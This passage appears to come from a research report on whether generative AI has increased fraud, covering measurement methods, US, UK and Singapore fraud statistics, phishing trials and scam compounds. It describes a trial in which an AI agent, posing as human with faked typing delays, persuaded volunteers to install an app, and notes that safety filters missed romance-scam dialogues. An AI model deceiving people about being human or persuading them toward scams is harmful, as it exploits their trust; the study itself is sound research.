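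Sudden changes in fraud rates are also hard to see when victims take months to notice they were scammed. Frontier Economics dated each scam to the day it happened, whereas UK Finance uses the day the bank closed the claim. UK Finance's count rose in 2025, partly because victims of older investment scams were only then reporting them. Even a sharp change in such scams would look gradual in UK Finance's figures.

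It is much easier to find a sudden rise in criminals' interest in AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* found that mentions of AI on the dark-web forum Dread rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. But *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which draws on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, found little disruption from AI so far, and most of it was in social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams.

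### Comparing types of fraud

Another approach is to compare frauds that depend heavily on AI's abilities with frauds that don't. Comparing fraudsters who use AI with those who don't is not enough, because large, well-organised gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools. This could explain why Chainalysis found that scams with financial links to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for the rest, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

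Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels:

AI effect = (high after − high before) − (low after − low before)

"High" and "low" are the amounts of fraud of the high-exposure and low-exposure types. The change in the low-exposure type stands in for everything else that happened. Suppose a country records these invented figures:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams (high exposure) | 1,000 | 1,350 | +350 |
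| Stolen cheques (low exposure) | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

The formula gives an AI effect of 300 extra romance scams. It assumes that romance scams and stolen cheques would have grown by the same amount without AI, and that AI had no effect on stolen cheques.

The second assumption fails if criminals switch from one type of fraud to the other. Suppose that without AI both types would have risen to 1,200, and that AI led criminals to commit 150 romance scams instead of 150 cheque thefts. The figures would match the table, and the formula would still give 300, although AI had added no frauds overall. Each switch counts twice, once as an extra romance scam and once as a missing cheque theft. Adding the two types together removes the double counting but leaves the researcher without a comparison group.

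The assumption of equal growth is also doubtful. Raval and Rosenbaum's estimates imply that a 5 per cent rise in employment would increase investment complaints by about 14 per cent and reduce identity theft complaints by about 9 per cent. A researcher who used identity theft as the low-exposure comparison during such a rise would find an "AI effect" of about 23 percentage points even if nobody had used AI. A good study would therefore show that the two types moved together for several years before 2022. Student cheating suits the design better, because the same students write both take-home essays and supervised exams.

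### The language test

Criminals who write bad Japanese or Estonian have trouble fooling native speakers. If chatbots removed that barrier, fraud in such languages should have risen after 2022 relative to fraud in English, which foreign scammers could already write. This comparison assumes nothing else made those countries easier to target at the same time.

Generative AI may have helped scammers target Japan, but the timing suggests that it didn't start the rise in scam emails. In The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025), an employee of the security company Proofpoint says that generative AI helped fraudulent emails "break through the language barrier". Proofpoint counted more than 500 million scam emails a month in 2025, up from between 100 and 200 million previously. It dates the start of the sharp rise to around February 2022, nine months before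 ChatGPT was released.

Events in 2026 suggest that the means of sending phishing emails matters at least as much as the wording. Japan's phishing reports fell steeply in February after malicious proxies and botnets (networks of hijacked machines that pass on criminals' traffic) were disabled, even though criminals had the same chatbots as in January. According to Katō, the share of phishing emails that appeared to come through such networks in China dropped from about 70 to 5 per cent. Even in June, during the burst from hijacked accounts, the council received only 72,370 reports, about a third of the monthly average for 2025.

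In Estonia, a rival explanation is that scammers recruited fluent Estonian speakers. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from the country's cyber security agency, RIA, says losses tripled in 2025 as the language barrier collapsed. But RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* says foreign call centres had recruited fluent Estonian speakers, and real people had made all the scam calls so far. Criminals did use AI to write phishing emails and build websites. A banker quoted in ERR News' *Bank fraud on the rise in Estonia* (2025) attributes the rise to both the use of Estonian and AI. A simple comparison of fraud in Estonian and English would therefore mix the effect of AI with that of recruiting Estonian speakers.

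Some language barriers to fraud fell before chatbots arrived. Insurance Journal's *Hi, I hope you are not busy?* (2019) reports that translation apps became good enough at Icelandic only around 2018, and describes scams that followed. A language-based test of whether AI caused a change would work best for languages that older software translated badly and newer models handle well.

Even a clear rise in one language might only mean that scammers had changed targets. In the third quarter of 2025, APWG, an international anti-phishing group, counted 892,494 phishing sites worldwide, down from more than 1.1 million the quarter before. That count covers sites rather than emails, so it doesn't prove that criminals turned from other countries to Japan. To rule out such a shift, a study would need to count fraud in the languages scammers might have left as well as the ones they entered.

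### Interruptions and staggered launches

If AI raises fraud, taking it away should lower fraud. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 31 March 2023, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half for two business days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased.

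The ban would be a poor test for most scams. It affected people in Italy, but those who defraud Italians may work from another country. A gang inside Italy could have got round the ban as easily as the programmers did, and many victims take longer than four weeks to notice a fraud. The ban would be a better test for frauds by local amateurs, such as padded expense claims, if weekly figures existed.

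A staggered launch allows the same kind of comparison over a longer period. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay for a difference-in-differences study, which counted everyone with access as treated, whether or not they used the tool. It found that access changed the petitions but not their outcomes. Likewise, AI could change what scammers write without making it more effective.

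The same method could work for a voice-cloning service that opened in one country first, provided that the criminals using it and their victims were both in that country. If the criminals targeted people abroad, fraud would rise in the comparison countries too, and the estimated effect would be too low.

### How big an effect would show

A study can have a sound design and still miss a real effect because fraud varies so much from year to year. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. The smallest effect on annual growth that a study can reliably detect is roughly

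minimum effect = k × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

where s is the standard deviation of annual growth (its typical distance from the average), n is the number of years before AI and m the number after. The multiplier k depends on the power and on the usual 5 per cent limit for false alarms. It is about 3.7 with five years before and one after.

Suppose losses grew by 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30 per cent in the five years before AI. The average is 25 per cent and s is 4.1 percentage points, so AI would have to add about 17 points in a year for the study to detect its effect. The study would detect growth of 42 per cent, but it might miss growth of 35 per cent, even if AI had caused the extra 10 points. With three years of data since AI arrived, k falls to about 3.4, and the study could detect an extra 10 points in each year.

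That series is unusually steady. If fraud's annual growth is typically 20 to 30 percentage points above or below its average, s is about 25. AI would then have to add about 100 points in one year, roughly doubling fraud, or about 60 points in each of three years.

Losses reported to the FBI rose by 33 per cent in 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), and by 26 per cent in 2025, according to *Scammers Are Using AI to Target You* (Palmer, 2026). Without the $893 million that the FBI tagged as involving AI, the 2025 increase would have been 20 per cent. So even if AI had caused all of the tagged losses and victims had recognised every case, a test based on annual totals would probably miss the effect. Not finding a jump in national losses is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

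Monthly figures make an effect of AI easier to detect, but each one adds less information than an independent figure would, because a bad month often follows another bad month. A good comparison series helps more. If subtracting it removed enough of the shared ups and downs to reduce s from 25 to 10 points, AI would have to add about 40 points in one year to be detectable, instead of 100.

### Gross and net effects

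AI's gross effect is the extra fraud that criminals' use of it would cause if defenders had no generative AI. The net effect is that amount minus the fraud that defenders' AI prevents. If criminals' AI would add 300 frauds and defenders' AI stops 200, the net effect is 100 more frauds. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) reports that security products now include scam detectors built on language models.

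A study of fraud after ChatGPT's release estimates something close to AI's net effect, because criminals and the people defending against them both got the technology. If the study measures fraud by counting complaints, its estimate also includes any change in reporting, including changes due to AI help with writing complaints, which Shin, Kim and Shin studied. The net effect matters for judging whether life has become riskier, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict voice cloning needs the gross effect of that tool, since banks could keep their detectors either way. Estimating a gross effect requires a case in which criminals gained a tool while the defences against them stayed the same.

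## Consumer fraud totals before and after 2022

Americans reported losing twice as much to internet crime in 2025 as in 2022. The total had almost tripled between 2019 and 2022, so reported losses grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it. In Britain, the number of frauds rose sharply after 2022, but the money lost hardly changed. In Singapore, both cases and losses fell in the first half of 2026.

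### Losses reported in the United States

The longest American series comes from the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. The table combines an FBI chart for 2018 with the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Change in losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 351,937 | $2.7 billion | | $7,700 |
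| 2019 | 467,361 | $3.5 billion | +30% | $7,500 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | +20% | $5,300 |
| 2021 | 847,376 | $6.9 billion | +64% | $8,100 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | $10.3 billion | +49% | $12,900 |
| 2023 | 880,418 | $12.5 billion | +22% | $14,200 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $19,400 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $20,700 |

Losses grew by an average of 43 per cent a year from 2019 to 2022 and 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. The American population grew by only a few per cent over the whole period, so losses per person rose almost as fast as the totals.

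Whether the 2025 total of about $21 billion looks high or low depends on how one extends the earlier trend. If losses had kept growing by 43 per cent a year, their average rate from 2019 to 2022, they would have reached about $30 billion, $9 billion more than the actual total. If they had kept rising by the same number of dollars each year, they would have reached about $17 billion, $4 billion less than the actual total. The same eight numbers are therefore consistent with AI arriving alongside either a slowdown or a surge. Extending the percentage growth makes more sense for a crime that expands by reinvesting its profits, but no series keeps growing that fast for long.

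The series is also too erratic to show whether AI raised the totals. Annual growth before ChatGPT ranged from 20 to 64 per cent. Under the power formula given earlier, AI would have had to add roughly 50 percentage points to growth in each of the three later years for a test to detect its effect reliably.

Most of the increase comes from larger losses per complaint. Between 2020 and 2024 the number of complaints rose by 9 per cent, while reported losses almost quadrupled. The average loss per complaint understates how much victims lost, because most complainants lose nothing. In 2024, 256,256 complaints, or 30 per cent, included a reported loss, and those losses averaged about $65,000. Investment fraud losses have risen from $3.3 billion to $8.6 billion since 2022, which accounts for half of the growth in total losses over that period.

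Reported losses for an age group can appear to rise simply because more complainants give their age. Complainants aged 60 or over reported $7.7 billion of losses in 2025, 60 per cent more than in 2024. But giving an age is optional, and more people did so in 2025, when complaints that included an age accounted for about 80 per cent of all losses, up from 69 per cent. Among those complaints, the older group's share of losses rose much less, from 42 to 46 per cent.

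The FBI's totals also include losses that are not consumer fraud. Business email compromise, which mostly hits companies, accounted for $3.0 billion in 2025, and about 15 per cent of the total comes from crimes the FBI does not class as cyber-enabled fraud. Excluding business email compromise changes the trend very little, as the remaining losses still rose by 29 per cent in 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count limited to consumers. Its database combines reports it receives directly with those from nearly 180 other sources. According to the FTC, people reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25 per cent more than in 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* takes its $15.9 billion figure for reported losses from the agency's testimony to Congress. The FTC puts the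 2025 rise at about 25 per cent, although the second published total is 27 per cent higher than the first, probably because late reports have since raised the 2024 figure.

Growth in the FTC's series also slowed. The agency testified that reported losses had risen by nearly 430 per cent since 2020, which implies losses of about $3 billion that year. The 25 per cent rise in 2024 implies about $10 billion for 2023. Losses therefore grew by nearly 50 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023 and by about 26 per cent a year afterwards. This supports the FBI's pattern less than it seems to, because the same victim may complain to both agencies and the FTC also collects reports from other government bodies.

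The reasons for the increase differed between the two years. In 2024 the number of people reporting fraud stayed at about 2.6 million, but the share who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent more people therefore reported losses, though the average loss was somewhat smaller. Scams may have become more convincing, as they would if AI improved them, or people who recognised a scam in time may have stopped reporting it. The FTC's figures are consistent with both explanations.

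In 2025 the number of reports rose to 3 million, and the FTC attributed part of the growth in losses to a sharp increase in people reporting that they had lost $100,000 or more. If 34,000 more people had each lost $100,000, they would account for the entire $3.4 billion rise but only a little more than 1 per cent of those who reported. Consumer groups also told The Spokesman-Review that people have become more willing to report losing money. If that is especially true of people who lost their retirement savings, reported losses could rise steeply without much change in the amount stolen.

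### An American survey with the opposite trend

Both agencies recorded their highest losses ever in 2025, but a large survey from the research company Javelin found that scam losses fell by 45 per cent, from $19.5 billion in 2024 to $10.7 billion in 2025. Losses to identity fraud, which Javelin counts separately, held steady at $27.3 billion. Biometric Update reported these results in *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*. The headline is misleading, because the figures cover scams of every kind and don't isolate those that used AI.

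The average scam victim lost $579 in 2025, down from $868 in 2024, according to Javelin Strategy & Research's *2026 Identity Fraud Study* (2026). Dividing total losses by these averages gives about 22 million victims in 2024 and 18 million in 2025.

Large losses are the most likely reason that Javelin's figures disagree with those of the FBI and the FTC. Javelin Strategy & Research says it bases its study on an online survey of 5,000 adults each autumn. The United States has about 265 million adults, so each respondent represents about 53,000 people. One respondent who had lost $100,000 would add $5.3 billion to the national estimate, half of Javelin's total for 2025. Such people are so rare that a sample of 5,000 may include one in some years and none in others. Researchers can avoid these swings by capping or discarding extreme answers, but the survey then leaves out the losses that have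 driven the official totals.

Javelin's 2025 estimate must be much too low. True losses should be much larger than reported ones, yet its estimate for all scam victims is a third smaller than the $15.9 billion in losses that consumers reported to the FTC that year. Unless those consumers greatly exaggerated, the survey captures ordinary scams, in which people lose a few hundred dollars, but misses most of the ruinous ones.

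A Gallup survey supports this explanation. It found that 5.8 per cent of American adults, or about 15 million people, were scammed in 2025, which is fairly close to the number Javelin's figures imply. But Gallup projected total losses of $68 billion, more than six times Javelin's total. The average loss in its survey was about $4,400. Estimates for 2024 differ even more, from Javelin's $19.5 billion to an FTC estimate of up to $195.9 billion, adjusted for underreporting.

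Changes in Javelin's method may also have contributed to the fall. The company revises its survey questions every year to keep up with new scams, according to PaymentsJournal's *Identity Fraud and the Erosion of Trust in the Age of AI*. Javelin lists "clearer scam definitions" among the reasons for the drop, along with greater public awareness and industry task forces. A clearer definition can help people avoid scams, but it can also lead respondents to stop counting an annoying purchase as a scam, which would lower reported losses even if actual losses stayed the same.

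Javelin also suggests that the 45 per cent fall occurred because scammers increasingly steal information instead of money. A victim who hands over a password in the autumn may not lose anything until the following year, and the loss may then count as identity fraud. The fall would then partly reflect the timing and classification of losses. The identity fraud total held steady, but the number of victims rose, so this explanation could still be right.

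The opposite trends can therefore both be real. Small scams may have become less common while a growing minority of victims lost far more. This could happen if most people have learned to ignore the usual messages and criminals put more effort into a few wealthy targets. The pattern would be weak evidence about AI's role, because AI could help with either kind of scam.

### Fraud incidents in England and Wales

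Britain has better data on the number of victims because its household survey, the Crime Survey, asks much the same questions every year. The survey estimated 3.4 million frauds in the year to March 2017, the first year with comparable figures, and 3.2 million in the year to March 2024. The estimate rose to 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. The ONS put it at 4.5 million in the year to June 2026, or about nine incidents for every 100 people aged 16 and over.

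On these figures, fraud was slightly lower seven years into the series than at its start, then rose by about 40 per cent in little more than two years. This is the clearest upturn in any of the national series, and it came after generative AI had spread.

Each annual estimate draws on crimes from nearly two years, because the interviews are spread over a year and each covers the previous 12 months. The survey for the year to March 2024 covers frauds from as early as April 2022, well before ChatGPT's release. The survey a year later is the first in which every fraud took place after the release. Comparing the two is therefore closer to a before-and-after test than it first appears, but the earlier survey also includes frauds that took place after the release. The pandemic also stopped face-to-face interviews, so there are no comparable estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022,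 and fraud could have risen and fallen again in that gap.

The latest increase came from bank and credit account fraud, which rose by 13 per cent to 2.8 million incidents. This is mostly the misuse of card and account details, which often involves little or no persuasion. Unauthorised access to personal information, a related crime, rose by 29 per cent to 689,000 incidents over the same year. That rise is consistent with a growing supply of stolen details, but it doesn't show how criminals got them.

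### British bank losses

Banks' records show the same rise in the number of frauds but almost no rise in the money lost. The table uses UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which covers payment fraud across the United Kingdom, including fraud against businesses. The last column gives card losses as a share of card spending.

| Year | Total losses | Cases | Average loss per case | Card fraud per £100 spent |
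|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £1,205 million | 3.07 million | £393 | 7.6p |
| 2021 | £1,314 million | 3.11 million | £423 | 6.3p |
| 2022 | £1,212 million | 2.99 million | £406 | 6.0p |
| 2023 | £1,168 million | 2.97 million | £394 | 5.8p |
| 2024 | £1,228 million | 3.68 million | £334 | 6.0p |
| 2025 | £1,280 million | 4.06 million | £315 | 5.7p |

Between 2022 and 2025, cases rose by 36 per cent and losses by 5.6 per cent. Consumer prices rose by roughly 14 per cent over the same period, so losses fell by about 7 per cent in real terms, to about £1.13 billion at 2022 prices. The exact price index doesn't affect whether losses fell in real terms, because prices rose by more than 5.6 per cent in 2023 alone.

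The card figures give a fraud rate, and inflation affects losses and spending equally. In 2025 criminals took 5.7p of every £100 spent on cards, slightly less than in 2022. Card losses rose by 7 per cent over the period, but spending rose faster. UK Finance publishes the rate back to 2016, but the figures from 2020 onwards are safer to use. The earlier ones look unreliable because, combined with the published losses, they imply that card spending fell by more than £200 billion between 2018 and 2019, when there was no recession.

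A case in these statistics is a defrauded card or account, so someone who loses money on two cards counts twice. Remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by post, accounts for about 976,000 of the 1.07 million cases added between 2022 and 2025. Banks refund almost all of these victims. According to UK Finance, criminals often trick cardholders into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a payment.

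UK Finance also estimates how much unauthorised fraud its members blocked. Including these blocked attempts, criminals tried to steal about £1.9 billion in 2022 and £2.4 billion in 2025, a rise of 26 per cent. The share they succeeded in stealing fell from 38 to 30 per cent, so the amount stolen fell slightly. This resembles the invented country described earlier, where attempts rose but defences improved. However, attempts had also totalled about £2.4 billion in 2020, so the rise since 2022 only returned them to their level before ChatGPT.

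No similar estimate exists for authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In its foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, describes a 62 per cent rise in scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025. Confirmed APP cases rose only 7 per cent that year. BioCatch counts what its own software flags, so some of the 62 per cent may come from better detection. If the figure is roughly right, most of the additional attempts failed.

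APP losses rose 19 per cent to £576 million in 2025, accounting for all of that year's increase in total losses. They were still just below the £583 million lost in 2021, before adjusting for inflation.

Revisions can reverse these trends. In the earlier UK Finance figures that Jagtiani and colleagues cited, the number of APP cases fell by 20 per cent in 2024 and losses fell by 2 per cent. In the 2026 report, cases in 2024 are almost level with 2023 and losses are up by 5 per cent. The earlier figures implied APP losses of about £450 million for 2024. The current figure is £484 million, which also raises the total for all payment fraud that year. UK Finance warns that it restates its data when it finds errors or receives more information, so the 2025 figures may change too.

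### Falling losses in Singapore

Singapore's police recorded 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, 14 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Losses fell by 18 per cent, from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). The police say scams and cybercrime have been declining since 2025. AI tools became cheaper and more capable over the same period.

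The fall is more informative because most of these scams relied on persuasion. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves. If better AI were enough by itself to raise losses from persuasion, those losses should have risen in a rich and highly connected country like Singapore. Something else evidently outweighed any effect AI had.

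Losses might have fallen further without AI. They also started from a very high level, which may have left more room to reduce them. In those six months, Singapore's police recorded losses of about US$53 per resident, while Americans reported about US$61 per person to the FBI in all of 2025. A drop in reporting could also explain part of the fall, though nothing suggests that Singaporeans became less willing to report fraud.

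### Whether the trends bend after 2022

The next table compares average annual growth in the main series before and after generative AI came into wide use. The periods differ because the series start in different years. The dividing year is 2023 for the FTC and the year to March 2024 for the Crime Survey.

| Series | Annual growth before | Annual growth after |
|---|---|---|
| FBI reported losses | 43% (2019–2022) | 27% (2022–2025) |
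| FTC reported losses | about 49% (2020–2023) | about 26% (2023–2025) |
| Crime Survey incidents | −1% (2017–2024) | 16% (2024–2026) |
| UK Finance cases | −1% (2020–2022) | 11% (2022–2025) |
| UK Finance total losses | 0% (2020–2022) | 2% (2022–2025) |
| UK APP losses | 7% (2020–2022) | 6% (2022–2025) |
| UK card fraud per £100 spent | −11% (2020–2022) | −2% (2022–2025) |

Growth in American losses slowed, from a near-tripling before 2022 to a doubling since. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom probably made the earlier growth unusually fast, so the slowdown isn't evidence that AI held fraud back. But anyone who attributes the doubling to AI has to explain what caused the larger increase before it.

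The two British counts of incidents turned upward at about the same time. UK Finance cases rose by 24 per cent in 2024, and the Crime Survey estimate rose by 31 per cent in the year to March 2025. The UK Finance count comes from bank records and the Crime Survey estimate from interviews, so a change in banks' reporting or in survey answers is unlikely to explain both increases. Britain probably had many more frauds in 2024 than in 2023.

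AI could have contributed to this by helping criminals quickly write fluent messages that trick large numbers of people out of card details and passcodes. The result would be many small thefts, which is what the bank data show. But thefts were getting smaller long before ChatGPT. The average loss in a remote purchase fraud fell by about 8 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022, from £300 to £178, and by about 9 per cent a year after that, to £132 in 2025. UK Finance attributes the decline to passcodes and other security checks.

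Whether the bank data show a change in trend also depends on the starting year. Remote purchase cases grew by 11 per cent a year from 2016 to 2021, reaching 2.4 million, then fell for two years before jumping in 2024. If the 2016 to 2021 growth rate had continued, there would have been about 3.7 million cases in 2025, compared with the actual 3.2 million. The recent rise looks like a break with the past when measured from the 2023 low, but more like a return to the earlier trend when measured from 2016.

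Fraud in the Crime Survey was flat from 2017 to 2024 and then rose, which makes the survey the national total most likely to reflect an effect of AI. But the latest increase came from misuse of cards and bank accounts, where AI's role is hardest to see. British losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal has to persuade the victim to pay, grew no faster after 2022 than before.

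## AI in phishing, impersonation and investment scams

Most of the increase in British fraud cases since 2022 comes from small thefts using stolen card details. Chatbots and voice cloning should matter more in scams that rely on persuasion, such as phishing, impersonation of a boss or a bank, and fake investments. Trials show that AI can do much of this persuading, and there is plenty of evidence that criminals use it. Even so, British losses have fallen in scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, while rising in those where the victim intends to pay the person who turns out to be a criminal.

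### The stages of a scam

Criminals have to find targets, make contact, build trust and get paid. In phishing, they make contact and build trust with a single email. In romance-baiting, where the criminal befriends or courts someone online and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment, building trust takes weeks or months.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian compounds that run these scams. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff contacted victims and built trust with them, mostly by typing from scripts. They passed victims who trusted them to a senior specialist, who dealt with the money.

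The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and draft replies from the chat history. Face-swapping software for short "verification" video calls was also routine. A minority described experiments in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once. OpenAI has also reported banning scam networks that used ChatGPT for scripts and translation.

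Nobody described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than running AI models. They also said bosses kept the final stage for their most skilled people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

The interviews are good evidence that AI use was common by 2025, but the researchers found their subjects through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so 34 out of 34 doesn't show that every compound used AI. The interviews are weaker evidence of how much more money the compounds made as a result. A worker who uses AI to write good Portuguese for the first time can reach new victims, but one who uses ChatGPT to tidy up English he could already write may only be saving time.

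### Trials of AI-written phishing

Researchers measure how well AI writes phishing emails by sending people harmless fakes and counting how many click the link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 participants, emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 drew more clicks than the control emails but far fewer than those a person had designed using a guide to persuasion.

A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that AI had caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. The researchers divided 101 people from university communities into four groups. One group got a reworked spam email, and another got an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote them an individual message. A human could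 correct the messages for one of these two groups, but this only raised the click rate from 54 to 56 per cent.

The largest trial that includes personalised emails is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. AI models running on the researchers' own computers wrote personalised emails to 3,310 people, and a phishing researcher wrote 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got a generic email written by AI or by a person.

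| Trial | Participants | Clicks on AI email | Clicks on human expert's email | Clicks on control or generic email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |

The 2024 trial had about 25 people in each group, so the margin of error on a click rate of 54 per cent is about 20 percentage points either way. The participants had also signed up for a $5 reward and expected targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click on a message from a stranger. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, about openings for research assistants, so the trial compared individual messages from AI with a single well-targeted message from people.

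In the German trial, the human expert did 2.4 times as well as the AI. The trial used smaller AI models that a criminal could run privately. The staff had been warned that fake phishing emails were coming, which helps explain the low click rates throughout. We can't tell from either trial how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

AI's clearer advantage is cost. Czybik and colleagues needed about $150 to send the AI emails, which got 330 clicks, or about 45 cents a click. The expert worked for almost half an hour per click. Heiding and colleagues estimated that an automated email cost about four cents, while researching and writing a similar one by hand took 34 minutes.

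The German trial also helps separate the effect of AI from that of personalisation. When both emails were generic, people clicked on the AI-written one no more often than on the human-written one, so fluent wording alone gave no advantage. However, the emails also differed in subject: one was a survey and the other a password reset.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate on phishing emails, but their comparison exaggerates the gain. Most people who got a generic email were staff a web search had found nothing about, and they clicked less often than their colleagues. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had a web presence, and about 6 per cent clicked. Compared with that group, AI personalisation raised the click rate by roughly three quarters.

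### A week of conversation with an AI

There is much less evidence on long conversations. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent, which added typing delays and small mistakes to seem human. The volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each stranger tried to persuade them to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam.

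The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of the volunteers, and the humans with 18 per cent. The volunteers also rated the AI higher for trust and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and one described it as "almost addictive".

Only 22 people finished the study, so the gap in compliance is about ten people against four. Since everyone talked to both partners, the statistical test depends on how many people complied with only one of them. The difference would narrowly pass the usual 5 per cent test if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and would fail if even one of them did not. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

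The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and, in many scam compounds, face violence if they miss their targets. The trial shows convincingly that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week without most people noticing. It is much less certain that it would beat a professional scammer, and nobody in the study risked any money.

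### Why more clicks may not mean more losses

A click is an early step in a theft. Suppose that criminals send 100,000 phishing emails and spam filters let 10,000 through. If 4 per cent of the recipients click, 400 people reach the fake website. If one in ten of them types in a password and the criminals empty a quarter of those 40 accounts, ten people are robbed.

Suppose AI raises the click rate from 4 to 10 per cent. If nothing else changes, the number of victims rises from 10 to 25. But the additional people who click may be warier when the website asks for a password. The criminals also need bank accounts to move the money through, and if they have only enough for 15 thefts, the number of victims rises by 50 per cent instead of 150 per cent.

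The trials also skip the first step, getting past the spam filter. The German university set its filter to let every test email through, and Heiding and colleagues toned down their control email until ordinary filters accepted it. In a separate test, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97 per cent of them. It wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15 per cent, which an email provider could not tolerate. Defenders so far have little protection against scams that develop slowly through conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through popular safety filters, which caught none of them because each message on its own looks like ordinary friendliness.

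Whether AI raises losses also depends on what the criminals would have sent otherwise. If they switch from generic spam to personal messages, the trials suggest they would get many more clicks. A gang that already paid someone to write good personal emails might get fewer clicks per email if it switched to AI, and gain only by sending more emails.

### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between early 2022 and April 2025. To identify AI-written emails, they used three detectors calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT. By their most precise method, AI wrote at least 51 per cent of the spam by April 2025, and about 14 per cent of the emails used for business email compromise.

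The use of AI to write these emails grew very quickly from almost nothing in 2022. It grew fastest in bulk mail, where each message matters least, and much more slowly in business email compromise. Detection may explain part of the difference, since business email compromise messages are often only a few lines long and give detectors little text to analyse.

Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author, Hao, as saying that attackers mainly used AI to remove errors "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers also seemed to be testing different wordings of the same message to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. Removing errors looks like displacement, but testing wordings could increase fraud by getting more messages delivered. The study can't show how often that worked, because it covers only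 emails that Barracuda stopped.

The share of spam written by AI also doesn't measure how much spam is sent. If AI writes half of all spam, the total may have doubled, or half the spammers may have switched to AI without sending more.

British bank data offer a rough check on whether AI-written email has led to larger losses. UK Finance uses a subset of cases to estimate where authorised push payment (APP) fraud begins. Fraud that began by email accounted for 12 per cent of the money lost in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2025. If these shares hold for all APP losses, the amount lost to such fraud fell from about £58 million to £40 million while AI took over much of the writing of scam emails. But the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4 to 24 per cent, and some of those cases may have started with an email. The figures also exclude card fraud, which often relies on card details stolen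 through phishing.

Cidon, another of the researchers, was more worried about audio than text. He told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that he feared "much more effective" impersonation of colleagues and executives once attackers widely adopted cheap voice cloning.

### The Arup deepfake

The best-known case of this kind took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering company, received a request for a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

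The employee doubted the written message until the video convinced him, so he probably would not have paid without it. This makes the case better evidence that AI caused a particular loss than anything in the trials or complaint totals.

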